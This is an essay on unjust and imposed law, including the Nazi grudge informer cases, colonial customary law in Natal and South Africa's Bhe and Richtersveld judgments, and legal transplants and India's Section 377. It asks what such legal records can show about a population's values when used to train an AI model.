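Whether a vicious rule is law at all was a pressing question in Germany after 1945. A case that reached the appeal court in Bamberg in 1949 became the standard example. In 1944 a soldier who was home for a day privately criticized Hitler to his wife and said it was a pity the July assassination attempt had failed. His wife, who wanted to be rid of him, reported the remarks to the local Nazi party leader. A military tribunal sentenced him to death, but the authorities sent him back to the front instead. After the war, prosecutors charged her under the criminal code of 1871 with unlawfully depriving him of his liberty. She replied that his remarks had been crimes under statutes of 1934 and 1938, so she had only helped to enforce the law.

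The German legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch (1946), in *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law*, had already proposed a way to deal with such defences. Radbruch blamed legal positivism, expressed in Germany by the slogan "a law is a law", for leaving lawyers unable to resist criminal statutes. He argued that the power to compel compliance does not create an obligation to comply, but that even an unjust statute provides legal certainty, which is itself part of justice. Radbruch's formula therefore treats an unjust statute as valid unless its conflict with justice becomes intolerable. It also holds that a statute was never law if its makers deliberately betrayed equality, which Radbruch considered the core of justice.

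Hart believed the Bamberg court had convicted the woman by declaring the Nazi statute void on moral grounds, and he objected to that method. He thought the statute was odious but had still been law. If Germans wanted to punish her, he argued, they should have passed an openly retroactive statute and admitted that they were sacrificing one principle to serve another. Hart preferred to say that "laws may be law but too evil to be obeyed", since everyone can understand that criticism without first settling what law is.

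Hart had the facts wrong. Dyzenhaus relates in *The Grudge Informer Case Revisited* that H. O. Pappe showed soon afterwards that the Bamberg judges had not struck down the statutes. They held that the tribunal had acted lawfully, but that the wife, who had no duty to report anything, had used it as an instrument. Hart acknowledged the correction in a footnote and asked readers to treat the case as hypothetical. In a very similar case in 1952, the Federal Supreme Court instead held that the court-martial itself had broken the law by stretching a ban on public remarks to cover a conversation between spouses and by imposing a grossly disproportionate sentence.

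That reasoning is close to the American legal theorist Lon Fuller's reply in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958). Fuller thought law has an inner morality, which requires, among other things, that governments publish their laws, that they mostly avoid retroactive ones, and that judges follow the law. The Nazis violated all these requirements, and their courts ignored even Nazi statutes when it suited them. In his view, a system that departs far enough from these requirements stops being a legal system, and one can show this without appealing to a higher law.

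*Dworkin and Unjust Law* (Dyzenhaus, 2022) quotes Ronald Dworkin's opinion that the old puzzle about evil law is "close to a verbal dispute", because everyone agrees that judges should not enforce such law. But the three views lead to different procedures for someone using legal records to teach a model values.

On Hart's view, a rule's legal validity is evidence of what officials would enforce, not of whether the rule was right. The learner should keep the rule as evidence of that enforcement. Hart also warns that Nazi judges might have chosen sentences very intelligently to frighten the public, and each sentence would then have been as it ought to be from the regime's point of view. Consistency across judgments is therefore no sign that the values behind them are worth learning, since a system could find coherent values that fit those sentences well and still be learning the values of a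 tyranny.

A designer who wants a model to learn only from law could use Radbruch's formula as a filter. It would exclude rules beyond the threshold of injustice as non-law and keep moderately unjust ones. But the formula does not consider whether the lawmaker was foreign. If the land ordinance let settlers acquire land by using it and denied this to villagers, it betrayed equality and was never law. If it applied one unsuitable test to everybody, it probably counts as law, although the villagers accepted it no more in this case than in the other. Radbruch also wanted only higher courts and legislatures to have the power to invalidate statutes, which suggests caution about leaving such a filter to individual developers.

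Fuller's approach takes more work with the archive, because the learner must compare statutes with judgments. A model given only the 1938 statute would infer that the regime tolerated private grumbling, and one given only the tribunal's judgments would misunderstand what the statute meant. Fuller also observed that ordinary private law deteriorated far less than the branches used against critics. If so, discounting everything produced under the regime equally would throw away usable contract cases along with the political trials. Fuller's approach helps most against inherited error, but a colonial land court that published its rules and followed them carefully would pass most of his tests.

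The informer cases also show how far official records can diverge from popular values. According to Pappe, the Federal Supreme Court accepted as common knowledge that the terror sentences had sharpened the public's sense of right and wrong. If so, a learner that took more death sentences as a sign of greater public support for them would have inferred the opposite of the truth. But the court had reason to think well of the German public, because the finding made it easier to hold that the informer must have known that informing was wrong.

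### Can later endorsement cure a bad origin?

Suppose the villagers' descendants, now citizens of the independent state, freely vote to keep the old land ordinance. Kolt and colleagues allow for something like this, since they say the legitimacy of law can also rest on social acceptance of what its rules require. The vote can give the ordinance a new and better source of authority from that day on, but it doesn't make the original source any more legitimate. A model that cites the rule should therefore cite the new statute.

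It is much harder to see how a vote could work retroactively. In July 1934, after Hitler had more than seventy party members killed, the cabinet passed a law declaring the killings lawful. Fuller uses this law to show what is wrong with statutes that make past illegal acts lawful, because the killings were murder when they happened. The descendants' vote is different because the victims' side is ratifying the past act. Even so, the descendants can waive their own claims to the pasture, but they can't make it true that their great-grandparents owed the fine.

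Endorsement is even less able to correct an inherited error. If the court wrongly recorded that the villagers had no idea of common ownership, the finding remains false even if their descendants have since come to prefer private plots. A model that relied on the finding would be right about the descendants' preferences only by accident, and it would still be wrong about how the earlier villagers understood ownership.

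Whether a community's acceptance can justify a rule's content depends on the kind of rule. Some rules are largely conventional, such as the form in which people must register a sale, and a community that has settled on one has a good reason to keep it wherever it came from. Other rules violate people's rights, and a majority's approval doesn't make those acceptable. The Encyclopedia quotes John Rawls's view that even consent to clearly unjust institutions creates no obligations. If the ordinance barred widows from holding land, the men's vote to keep it would not make it fair to the widows.

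The endorsement must also be independent of the thing endorsed. Stilz's conditions, such as the freedom to express dissent, deal with fear and indoctrination, but models can undermine independence in another way. If citizens learned about their land law mainly from an assistant that had itself learned from the old court's judgments, those judgments would partly cause their approval. A developer who then treated the approval as new evidence would be counting the court's judgments twice.

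### When the source disappears

When the herder gets an answer from the land office's model that common grazing creates no property, with no mention of the court, the rule looks like a neutral fact about land. Leaving out the court doesn't make the rule worse, but it makes objections harder to raise. The herder can't argue that the magistrate was under orders, or deny the court's authority, if she doesn't know the rule came from a court.

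Hart favoured a retroactive statute largely for the sake of candour. He argued that officials who face a choice between evils should not disguise it as the routine application of law. A land office that passes on the model's answer as a plain result also disguises a choice, which is to keep following the land court. Fuller, who objected to secret law, noted that unpublished instructions to officials can affect citizens' rights as much as any statute. A rule that guides a land office from inside a model's weights is at least as hard for a citizen to look up as those instructions.

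Kolt and colleagues list reason-giving among the advantages of legal institutions, and note that in American administrative law the legality of a decision can depend on the reasons officials gave for it. They would like AI systems to offer legally valid justifications too, but concede that current methods of explaining a model's output are often unreliable. A model's explanation of where its grazing rule came from may therefore cite a respectable modern statute that had little influence on the rule.

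Naming the source may also lead people to reject a sound rule because it came from a colonial court. The ban on theft would carry the same label as the grazing rule. But the label gives the herder grounds to ask what else supports the grazing rule, and the land office should have to answer before it turns her away.

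## How do imposed institutions distort the records they keep?

To judge how far to trust the land court's finding about the pasture, a reader needs to know how the court reached it and how the text survived. Litigants, interpreters, judges, clerks and archivists all make choices as a village quarrel becomes a document that a model can train on, and each choice can remove or alter evidence of what the affected population valued. Colonial customary law is useful for studying these choices because the courts that applied it claimed to enforce the population's own norms, and historians can sometimes check whether they did.

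Much of this law grew out of indirect rule, the practice of governing a colony through chiefs and local custom. This cost far less than sending enough officials to govern directly. Theophilus Shepstone set up an early version in Natal, now part of South Africa, after Britain annexed it in the 1840s. The colony created African reserves, appointed chiefs where there had been none, and had chiefs and white magistrates apply "native law" to Africans. In 1878 it wrote this law down in the Natal Code.

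### A dispute over a dead twin's cattle

McClendon's *'A Dangerous Doctrine'* follows one inheritance dispute through this system. The Mazibuko family lived on a white-owned farm in the Estcourt district of Natal. Nyovana Mazibuko had worked in Johannesburg for several years and sent money home to his twin brother, Kula, to buy cattle. When Nyovana died without an heir, their elder brother Dhlozi claimed the 38 cattle and 18 goats. Everyone agreed that the eldest brother would normally inherit, but Kula argued that by custom twins were one person, so the animals were still his. At the funeral, on Dhlozi's own orders, the family had buried Kula's clothes and sticks with the body and given Nyovana's to Kula.

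The local chief, Peni Mabaso, ruled for Kula. Dhlozi appealed to the white Native Commissioner in 1929 and won, although no other witness supported his account of the custom. The Native Appeals Court upheld the decision, so the version of custom that had lost in the chief's court became part of the written law.

### Who sued, and in which court

Court records cover only disputes that somebody could and did bring. Under the Natal Code, women were legal minors for life and could sue only with a male guardian. Both Mazibuko brothers hired lawyers, whose fees were high for tenant families. Cases brought by women or poor people are therefore likely to be scarce, but that doesn't show that these people had few grievances.

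African litigants could also choose their court, starting with the chief or going straight to the commissioner, and anyone who lost before the chief could appeal. A litigant whose claim was weak locally but fitted the Natal Code had good reason to take it to the commissioner, so the higher courts probably heard a disproportionate number of such claims.

These courts also heard only some kinds of dispute. Customary law governed mainly marriage, bridewealth and inheritance among Africans, while the colony's own law governed crime and Africans' dealings with whites. Because the colony gave no court the job of applying African law to white farmers, someone who read only the customary cases might conclude that African law had few rules about outsiders who took land.

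### What the translation changed

Magistrates who didn't speak the local language relied on African interpreters and clerks. In the collection *Intermediaries, Interpreters, and Clerks* (2006), the historians Benjamin Lawrance, Emily Osborn and Richard Roberts show how these employees used their position to gain influence of their own.

Translating a customary role into a European legal term can distort the record even when the translator is honest. In the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Bhe and Others v Khayelitsha Magistrate and Others* (2004), a case about inheritance under customary law, Justice Sandile Ngcobo discussed the *indlalifa*, the person who takes over from a dead family head. Lawyers had equated the *indlalifa* with an heir. An heir in European law owns what he inherits, but the *indlalifa* controlled the property on the family's behalf, had to support the dependants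 from his own pocket if necessary, and could lose the position if he failed them. Many English-language judgments say that the eldest son "inherits", and a model trained on them might learn that the community valued his ownership over his sisters' security.

### What the judge thought relevant

The Native Commissioner wanted to know how old the twin custom was. Kula and the chief both said that in the old days people had killed one of each pair of twins, which implied that succession between twins started later. The commissioner concluded that the custom was at most fifty or sixty years old and could not displace the right of the eldest, which Africans had supposedly observed "from time immemorial". The appeal judges agreed that it would be a "dangerous doctrine" to let a modern development override such a law.

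For proof of custom, the judges looked to European legal writers, who wanted many witnesses, an unbroken chain of decisions and living usage. Kula had witnesses and examples of recent usage, but he could hardly have produced a chain of decisions, because chiefs' courts kept no written records before the 1950s. The judges also cited missionaries' accounts of how other African peoples treated twins, as if there were one African view. Under cross-examination, the chief said that Shepstone, a colonial official, had laid down the rule that all the property in a homestead belonged to its head. Nobody in court seems to have asked whether this supposedly immemorial rule came partly from him.

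Testing custom by its age caused the distortion here. Most of the African witnesses assumed that custom changes, but the court treated a change in custom as a departure from it. McClendon connects this with 1920s policy, when officials feared a radical union that had won tens of thousands of rural members and hoped chiefs and senior men would keep the countryside orderly. A court with that aim would probably have favoured the eldest brother whatever people in Estcourt thought about twins, so its ruling is weak evidence of their custom. The chief's ruling is better evidence, because chiefs usually gained from rules that favoured seniority, yet this chief decided against the senior man.

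### The repugnancy clause

Courts in British colonies could also refuse to apply customs under a repugnancy clause, which usually told them to reject any that were "repugnant to natural justice, equity and good conscience". Judges relied on their own consciences to decide. One president of South Africa's Native Appeal Court saw nothing objectionable in the rule that a woman could not sue unaided, because the country's European law put some married women under a similar restriction. Courts thus tended to reject customs that seemed strange to officials and accept those that resembled the officials' own.

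A 1988 South African statute kept a version of the clause but barred courts from using it against lobola, the cattle or money that a groom's family gives the bride's. The clause has since fallen out of use because courts now test custom against the constitution.

Woodman (2011) points out in *Legal pluralism in Africa* that refusing to recognise some customs distorts the others. A court might enforce a husband's rights over his children but refuse to enforce the payments that gave him those rights. The surviving rule then looks like plain male power, although the people who lived by it may have seen it as one side of an exchange between two families. Litigants also stop pleading customs that the court will reject, so a learner can't treat a custom's absence from the judgments as evidence that nobody followed it.

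### What was written down and kept

The chief's judgment in the Mazibuko case, the one made closest to the village, left no document of its own. Historians know about it only because Dhlozi appealed and the commissioner called the chief to explain himself. If the brothers had accepted the ruling, there would be no record of it, so the archive is missing the chiefs' decisions that satisfied everyone. Only a small percentage of the commissioners' court records from the period survive.

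The surviving file contains the testimony of Kula, the chief and the other witnesses, so it preserves the evidence against the court's conclusion. A historian who reads the whole file can reconstruct the argument about twins, but a developer who collects only appeal judgments, which are usually easier to find in print and in databases, will get the rule about the eldest son and the judges' reasons for disbelieving everyone else.

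### Did officials invent customary law?

Some historians think the Mazibuko case was typical of a larger process. In *Law, Custom and Social Order*, Chanock (1985) argued from the history of Malawi and Zambia that customary law took shape during the colonial period, as African ideas about law met British ones. Wage labour was giving young men and women a way to escape their elders' control. The elders told officials that custom had always given them this control, and the officials, who wanted order, were inclined to believe them.

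Terence Ranger argued more broadly in *The Invention of Tradition in Colonial Africa* (1983) that officials who thought they were respecting ancient custom created something new by making fixed rules out of loose, changing practices. In *Citizen and Subject* (1996), Mahmood Mamdani described the result as "decentralized despotism". Colonial governments ruled rural Africans through chiefs who made rules, judged disputes and punished offenders, and they called all of it custom.

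If this is right, collecting more records won't remove the error. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of judgments, but these mostly favour senior men, because senior men told the courts what custom was. A learner with more judgments would only become more confident in those men's account of custom.

Other historians think officials had less power to manipulate African institutions than the theory of invention suggests. The survey article *Neo-Traditionalism and the Limits of Invention in British Colonial Africa* (2003), by Thomas Spear, argues that officials depended on chiefs whom people regarded as legitimate, and that chiefs kept that legitimacy only by looking after their communities. People also went on reinterpreting tradition for themselves. Ranger later preferred "imagined" to "invented", partly because Africans had done so much to shape these traditions.

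The Mazibuko case supports both sides. Officials imposed a rigid rule, but they did not invent it from nothing, since Kula himself accepted that the eldest brother usually inherits. The chief also took the side that the theory of invention would not predict. In such records, points on which opponents agreed deserve more trust than points on which officials and elders shared an interest. Both brothers' acceptance of the general rule is therefore fairly good evidence that it was a local norm, at least among men, though their sisters might have described it differently.

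### Official and living customary law

South African lawyers distinguish official customary law, custom as written down in statutes, codes, judgments and textbooks, from living customary law, the norms a community actually follows and treats as binding. The distinction became important after 1994, when the new constitutional order gave customary law a status comparable to that of the European-derived common law.

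In *Alexkor v Richtersveld Community* (2003), the Constitutional Court of South Africa decided what rights a Nama community had held in land where a state-owned company was mining diamonds. The court advised caution with textbooks and old authorities because their writers often saw custom "through the prism of legal conceptions that are foreign to it". It relied instead on evidence of what the community had done. The community fined outsiders who grazed animals on its land without permission. In 1847 a trader settled there only after getting the captain's consent and agreeing to pay, and the community later granted mineral leases. The court concluded that the community had owned the land in common, including the minerals.

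Some of this evidence came from outsiders' papers. A missionary's diary recorded a protest that the captain had rented out some of the best grazing land without his council's consent. The diary was useful because it described what people did and what they objected to, which the missionary could record without a theory of ownership. Likewise, the land court's lists of who grazed cattle where might be more useful than the magistrate's finding that nobody owned the pasture.

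The following year, *Bhe* raised the harder problem of what to do when evidence is missing. Vuyo Mgolombane had died in 2002, leaving two young daughters and no will. A magistrate applied male primogeniture, the rule that the nearest senior male relative inherits, and made Mgolombane's father the sole heir. The father planned to sell the family's home to pay for the funeral. In a second case, Charlotte Shibi had lost her brother's estate to a male cousin under the same rule.

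The majority of the judges held that primogeniture unfairly discriminated against women and against children born outside marriage. They called official customary law "a poor reflection, if not a distortion of the true customary law". The country's Law Reform Commission had reported that widows often took over their husbands' land and that in some places the youngest son might be replacing the eldest as heir. But the majority thought they had too little evidence of the current living law to revise the official law. They applied the general Intestate Succession Act, with changes to allow for several wives, until Parliament could legislate. The court had notified the National House of Traditional Leaders of the case, but the House made no submission.

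Ngcobo agreed that excluding women was unconstitutional but objected to this remedy. He observed that nobody in the case had tried to establish the living law and that the Intestate Succession Act assumed a nuclear family. He would have dropped the word "male" from the rule, so that an eldest daughter could take over from her father. That would have kept more of the customary system, but he would still have been revising the textbook rule, because he had no more evidence of living practice than his colleagues did.

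Critics say that the court replaced custom instead of finding out what it was. Osman (2019), in *The Consequences of the Statutory Regulation of Customary Law*, argues that a later statute, which essentially codified *Bhe*, made the replacement lasting. Customary succession was mainly about choosing someone to take on the dead person's responsibilities, whereas the statute divides up property without providing for the successor's duty to support the family. The critics' description is largely correct, since the majority admitted that they could not determine the living law. Their argument is less convincing as an objection to the result for Mgolombane's daughters. The rule would have been just as discriminatory if research had shown that most people really did exclude daughters, so correcting an error about what a community values doesn't settle whether to enforce those values.

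Osman cites research showing that officials who handle estates now follow the statute rather than customary principles. Recent estate files are therefore also poor evidence of living custom, even though a democratic government produced them.

Scholars also dispute how sharp the line between official and living law is. Anthony Diala argues that living customary law is an academic construct that litigants don't use. Parties in court plead whichever version helps them, so a judgment may record a real practice that only a minority follows. Writing down a living norm also makes it official and may stop it from changing. Official law can also change practice, because people who expect a court to apply a code may start arranging their affairs to suit it. Before *Bhe*, South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal remarked that many Black South Africans still wanted their estates to pass by male primogeniture.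 Whether a rule is official or unwritten is therefore not enough to show whether it is authentic.

### Anglo-Hindu law

In India the British made a nearly opposite mistake. Warren Hastings, the governor of Bengal, decided in 1772 that the East India Company's courts should apply Islamic law to Muslims and the law of the Shastras, the learned Sanskrit texts, to Hindus in matters such as marriage and inheritance. Eleven Brahmin scholars compiled a digest in Sanskrit. Others translated it into Persian, and Nathaniel Halhed, a Company employee, translated the Persian into English in 1776. Judges at first consulted pandits, Hindu scholars attached to the courts, but many judges distrusted them. The judge William Jones learned Sanskrit partly to avoid depending on them. In 1864 the government abolished the pandits' posts, and judges then relied on translations and earlier British decisions.

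The judges in Natal rejected living witnesses because the custom they described was too new. The courts in Bengal used old and genuinely Indian texts, but treated them as statutes that all Hindus obeyed. The texts were works of scholarship that often contradicted one another, and many communities, especially lower castes, lived by local customs instead. In the 1870s J. H. Nelson, a British judge in Madras, complained that the courts were imposing Sanskrit law on people who had never lived by it. The Privy Council, the empire's highest court, had accepted in 1868 that clear proof of usage outweighed the written texts, but anyone who claimed to follow a different custom still had to prove it.

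Replacing colonial judgments with indigenous texts therefore wouldn't necessarily correct a training set, because an authentic text may still represent only the few people who could write it. A developer who used the Shastras as a record of what Hindus valued would repeat Hastings's error.

### Reading records against their makers' purposes

Historians have developed ways to use the archives of imposed institutions without accepting their makers' view of events. Michel-Rolph Trouillot's *Silencing the Past* (1995), a study of how historians neglected the Haitian Revolution, distinguishes four points at which silences enter history: when people create a source, assemble an archive, retrieve material from it, and decide afterwards what was important. Better searching can repair only the omissions made during retrieval, so it can't recover the words of a chief's judgment if nobody wrote them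 down.

Ann Laura Stoler's *Along the Archival Grain* (2009), about the Dutch East Indies, recommends closely studying what officials worried about and which categories they used before trying to read past them. The Natal judges' alarm about a "dangerous doctrine" is good evidence that they feared for the authority of senior men, though it is little help in learning about twins. Other historians look for what officials recorded incidentally. Marjoleine Kars used about 900 testimonies that Dutch interrogators took from enslaved people after a revolt that began in 1763 in Berbice, in South America. The witnesses spoke under pressure, but they described their own experiences.

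Luthra, Todorov and colleagues (2022) tried to do some of this reading by computer, using wills from the Dutch East India Company, which ruled trading settlements in Asia in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. About 10,000 wills survive in the Dutch National Archives, and a much larger set is in Jakarta. Nineteenth-century archivists indexed the Dutch set by name but listed only the European men who made the wills, even when a husband and wife had made one together.

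An index of the men who made wills leaves out the other people named in them. It could list Thiberius Domingo, a Company bookkeeper, but not Poedak and Bermoela, two enslaved people he freed in his will on condition that they first joined the Reformed Church. Domingo left his estate to an adopted son aged eleven months. If the boy died before he grew up or married, Poedak, the boy's mother, would get a third.

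Most software for finding people in texts looks for names, but the wills often mention enslaved people without naming them. Luthra and colleagues therefore marked up 2,193 pages by hand, including phrases such as "the male slave", and noted each person's gender, legal status and role in the will where the text gave them. They then trained models to find such mentions. Even counting partial matches as correct, the best model found only about 59 per cent of the marked people, places and organisations. The models also worked from machine transcriptions of old handwriting, which got 5 to 7 per cent of characters wrong in the archive's tests.

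Luthra and colleagues acknowledge that such tools can impose dubious categories of their own. The Dutch word *vrije*, "free", could describe someone whose owner had released them, the freeborn child of such a person, or an Asian resident who had never been enslaved. The researchers had no clear way to tell these uses apart, so they gave all three the same label. A historian who searched the wills for people freed from slavery would therefore also find people who had never been enslaved.

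## Do imposed laws stay rejected?

Even an accurate record of the villagers' hostility to the land court would describe people who died long ago. Their descendants might rely on the court's grazing rule, or resent it as much as the villagers did. Comparative lawyers discuss such changes in their work on legal transplants, which are rules or whole legal systems that move from one society to another, by choice or by force. They disagree about how closely a society's law reflects its values, and so about what a rule's survival shows about those values.

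### Does a rule keep its meaning when it moves?

Watson (1974), in *Legal Transplants*, argued that societies borrow most of their law, and denied that law is closely connected to the society that uses it. One of his examples is the rules on married couples' property that spread from the Visigoths to the rest of the Iberian peninsula, then from Spain to California and on to other western states. Watson thought lawyers borrowed so much because they preferred rules with some authority behind them to rules they invented themselves. Bakardjieva Engelbrekt, in *Legal and Economic Discourses on Legal Transplants*, quotes his later, blunter explanation: "Borrowing is much easier than thinking." If he was right, an imposed rule can last for generations, whatever everyone else thinks of it, because lawyers are used to it.

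Legrand, in *A Impossibilidade de “Transplantes Jurídicos”*, the Portuguese translation of a 1997 essay, objected that a rule is more than its wording. Interpreters supply much of its meaning from their education and culture, so only "a meaningless form of words" can move from one country to another. If the villagers' descendants register the pasture in one man's name but treat him as its caretaker, they are using the colonial register without having accepted the colonial idea of ownership. Watson replied that nobody would expect a borrowed rule to work exactly as it did at home, and that shared rules still make two legal systems much more alike. His reply is reasonable as legal history, but it doesn't help a learner that has only the register and can't tell whether the man is an owner or a caretaker.

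Kahn-Freund (1974), in *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law*, placed legal rules on a scale between a kidney, which a new body may reject, and a carburettor, which needs only a competent mechanic. Rules about trade and transport are closer to the carburettor, while rules about family, inheritance and crime are closer to the kidney. A rule's position on the scale can change. Kahn-Freund thought that climate, religion and ways of earning a living were becoming weaker obstacles to borrowing, especially among industrial countries, while differences in political power were becoming stronger ones. His example was Ireland, whose constitution banned divorce while England was making it easier, and he wondered whether Ireland would ever accept divorce. Irish voters removed the ban in 1995, by about half a percentage point.

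Teubner's *Legal Irritants* (1998) proposed a different metaphor, in which a foreign rule irritates the law and the parts of society connected with it, setting off changes that nobody planned. His example was the continental duty of good faith, which a European directive brought into British contract law. Land registration could have similar effects. Families might divide their herds to match the registered plots and arrange marriages to keep titles together, until their grandchildren wanted to keep the register because their way of life depended on it. Their support would be real, but the register would have helped produce it.

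### The transplant effect

In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2001; journal version 2003), Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard tested whether the way a country received its law affects how well its institutions work. They reasoned that people will use law, and pay for courts to enforce it, only if it makes sense to them. Judges who don't share the assumptions behind an imported rule may apply it in ways its makers never intended, or ignore it.

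The study covered 49 non-socialist countries. Ten were origins, which had developed their formal legal order largely by themselves: Britain, the United States, France, Germany, Austria, Switzerland, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. The other 39 were transplants, which had received theirs from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth century.

Berkowitz and colleagues classed a country with transplanted law as receptive if it had adapted the law to local conditions or if its people already knew the law's basic principles. Japan qualified because it compared French and German models and left room for local custom. The English settlers in Australia already knew the law they brought with them, so Australia qualified too. Eleven countries met at least one condition, and the researchers classed the 28 that met neither as unreceptive.

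The researchers measured what they call legality using five ratings from 1980 to 1995, each on a scale from zero to ten. The ratings covered the efficiency of the judiciary, the rule of law, the absence of corruption, and the risks that a government would seize property or repudiate contracts, with higher scores for lower risks. Because the ratings tended to rise and fall together, the researchers merged them into one index using principal components analysis, a statistical method for summarising related measures. The index retained about 85 per cent of the variation in the ratings and had a standard deviation of 4.3 points.

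Unreceptive transplants scored about 3 points lower than origins, or 70 per cent of a standard deviation, after the researchers allowed for legal family and membership of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Receptive transplants did about as well as origins. Unreceptive countries were also poorer, but the researchers found no effect on income beyond that of lower legality. They estimated that if Colombia, which copied Spain's commercial code almost blindly, had been receptive, its income per person in 1994 would have been about $3,785 instead of $1,400.

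The gap persisted across several checks. Berkowitz and colleagues reclassified Mexico, Spain and Portugal as half receptive, and in another check treated the United States, Finland and Norway as receptive transplants. With a different set of ratings from 1997 and 1998, the gap grew to 87 per cent of a standard deviation. A statistical test indicated that they should not have merged those newer ratings into a single index, but the gap also appeared when they analysed the ratings separately.

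The adjustment for OECD membership is less convincing. Only four of the 28 unreceptive transplants were members, compared with 18 of the other 21 countries, which makes it hard to separate the effects of membership and transplantation. Poor institutions may also have kept some countries out of the OECD, as the researchers acknowledge. If so, adjusting for membership hides part of the effect they were trying to measure.

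### Working institutions and accepted institutions

A country could count as a receptive transplant even if its people hadn't accepted the law willingly. Canada and New Zealand, like Australia, qualified because their settlers knew English law, although Berkowitz and colleagues note that settlers seized power from the indigenous population by violence. Ireland qualified because English law had replaced native Irish law by the middle of the seventeenth century, yet in 1920 people in much of Ireland deserted the British courts. Thailand counted as unreceptive, although no European power colonised it.

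The legality index doesn't measure popular acceptance either. Its ratings came from firms that assessed risks for international investors, and a court can enforce contracts efficiently even when most of the population thinks the court has no legitimate authority. The sample includes South Africa, where the Black majority could not vote in national elections for nearly all of the period from 1980 to 1995.

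The study gives a learner reason to distrust statutes as evidence of conduct. Receptive and unreceptive transplants protected shareholders about equally well on paper, so the difference in legality probably came from what courts and officials did with the law. A learner that inferred how people behave from an unreceptive country's commercial code would often be wrong, even if the country had copied the code voluntarily.

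Berkowitz and colleagues found that a country's legal family, such as common law or French law, could not alone explain differences in legality. They were partly answering legal origins theory, which the economist Rafael La Porta and three colleagues developed in the 1990s. La Porta's group argued that a country's legal family influences how well its law protects investors, and through that its markets and growth. Common law countries averaged 4.0 on the group's index of shareholder rights, and French-law countries averaged 2.3. Some economists concluded that poor countries should import the common law.

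Later researchers questioned the data behind legal origins theory. In *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited* (2010), Holger Spamann rechecked the shareholder-rights scores of 46 countries against their laws and corrected the scores of 33. The corrected scores no longer supported the claim that common law countries protected shareholders better. Countries are also hard to sort into legal families. La Porta's group put Thailand in the English family, although French and Belgian advisers had helped to write its codes.

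*Legal Origin or Colonial History?* (2011), by Daniel Klerman, Paul Mahoney and colleagues, raised the broader problem that most countries outside Europe got both their legal family and their policies on matters such as education from whoever colonised them. Where the colonising power and the legal family didn't match, the researchers found strong evidence that colonial influences other than law accounted for differences in growth. The transplant effect is open to a similar objection, because colonies with many European settlers differed from others in many ways besides their familiarity with English law.

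### Why new states kept colonial law

Most colonies became independent with colonial law still in force. A new government could hardly repeal it all at once, because marriages, land titles and prison sentences depended on it. Article 372 of India's 1950 constitution kept existing laws in force until a legislature or other authority changed them. Other places enacted reception statutes, which adopt the law of another country as it stood on a stated date. *Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions* (Graziadei, 2006) describes many American states doing this after independence. They left out any English law that conflicted with their constitutions.

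Kenya's parliament passed a Judicature Act in 1967, less than four years after independence. The Act applies English common law, and the general statutes in force in England on 12 August 1897, as far as Kenyan circumstances permit. Parliament kept the date that the colonial authorities had used, which suggests that it retained these laws more for convenience than because it approved of them.

An imposed law can also be convenient because it helps the new rulers. India kept the sedition law under which a British judge had imprisoned Mohandas Gandhi in 1922. Judges and lawyers trained under the old system also had a reason to keep it, because replacing it would have made much of their knowledge useless.

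Keeping some parts of an imposed law and removing others is better evidence of endorsement than leaving it unchanged. French armies carried the Napoleonic civil code of 1804 across much of Europe, and many countries kept it or a modified version after Napoleon's defeat. Graziadei explains that much of the code drew on a legal heritage those countries already shared, and that its loose wording made it easy to adapt. Reformers often removed the parts they disliked, such as the articles on marriage and divorce. Because they had considered the code and rejected some of it, their decision to keep the rest is some evidence of their views.

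Suppose, for illustration, that a legislature seriously reviews one inherited rule in twenty. It repeals four-fifths of the reviewed rules that the public rejects and keeps all those that the public accepts. Overall, 96 per cent of rejected rules and all accepted rules survive, so survival alone is almost no evidence of acceptance. Among reviewed rules, only 20 per cent of rejected rules survive, so surviving a review multiplies by five the odds that the public accepts a rule. This result depends on the legislature responding to the public, which a parliament dominated by landowners might not do on questions of land.

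### Section 377 of the Indian Penal Code

A commission led by the British politician Thomas Macaulay drafted the Indian Penal Code in the 1830s, and the colonial legislature enacted a revised version in 1860. Section 377 punished "carnal intercourse against the order of nature" with up to life imprisonment. Indians had no elected representatives to debate it, and Macaulay's commission had said it would include nothing that might provoke public discussion of the "revolting subject". The wording left judges to decide which acts it covered. In 1925 a court in Sind extended it to oral sex, reasoning that this could not lead to conception.

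Disapproval of same-sex relations in India was older than the Code. The Laws of Manu, an ancient Sanskrit text, prescribe a ritual bath for a high-caste man who has sex with another man, and much harsher penalties for some acts between women. Section 377 added the threat of long imprisonment for men across British India under a single criminal code. So it is too simple to say either that the British introduced the prejudice or that they merely wrote down Indian morality.

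When the Naz Foundation, an HIV organisation, challenged the section in the Delhi High Court, the Indian government defended it as local morality. The Home Ministry argued that Indian society disapproved of homosexuality strongly enough to justify making it a crime, but the government's own AIDS agency told the court that the section was driving people away from HIV prevention. In 2009 the High Court ruled that the section could not apply to private, consensual sex between adults.

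Suresh Koushal, an astrologer, and several religious groups appealed, and the Supreme Court restored Section 377 in 2013. One of its reasons was that Parliament had amended the Penal Code many times without changing the section, even after the Law Commission recommended deleting it in 2000. The court treated the section's survival as a sign of endorsement. That inference is stronger here than for a law nobody had looked at, since legislators knew about the recommendation. But they may have wanted to avoid an unpopular subject, and their silence doesn't show which of them would have voted to create the crime.

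Singapore's parliament came closer to explicitly endorsing an imposed law. In 2007 it debated a petition against Section 377A, a 1938 colonial law that criminalized sex between men. It kept the law after the prime minister argued that society remained conservative, but repealed it in 2022.

In *Navtej Singh Johar v Union of India* (2018), five judges of India's Supreme Court unanimously overruled the 2013 decision and held that consensual sex between adults in private was not a crime. Courts normally presume that a statute is constitutional, partly because legislators understand the needs of their own people. Justice Rohinton Nariman refused to apply that presumption to the Penal Code because a foreign legislature had made it.

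The judges struck down the law because it violated constitutional rights to equality, dignity, privacy and expression. Its colonial origin only removed an argument in its favour. Chief Justice Dipak Misra wrote that constitutional morality must prevail over the morality of the majority, so even proof of overwhelming public support would not have saved the law.

The public may well have been less liberal than the court. The Pew Research Center found that 15 per cent of Indians surveyed in 2014 thought society should accept homosexuality, rising to 37 per cent in 2019. The survey didn't ask about punishment, so some of the others may still have opposed imprisoning people for it. But the figures make it hard to claim that Indians as a whole had always rejected the colonial law. The minority it threatened had the clearest reason to reject it.

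### Damages for a broken contract

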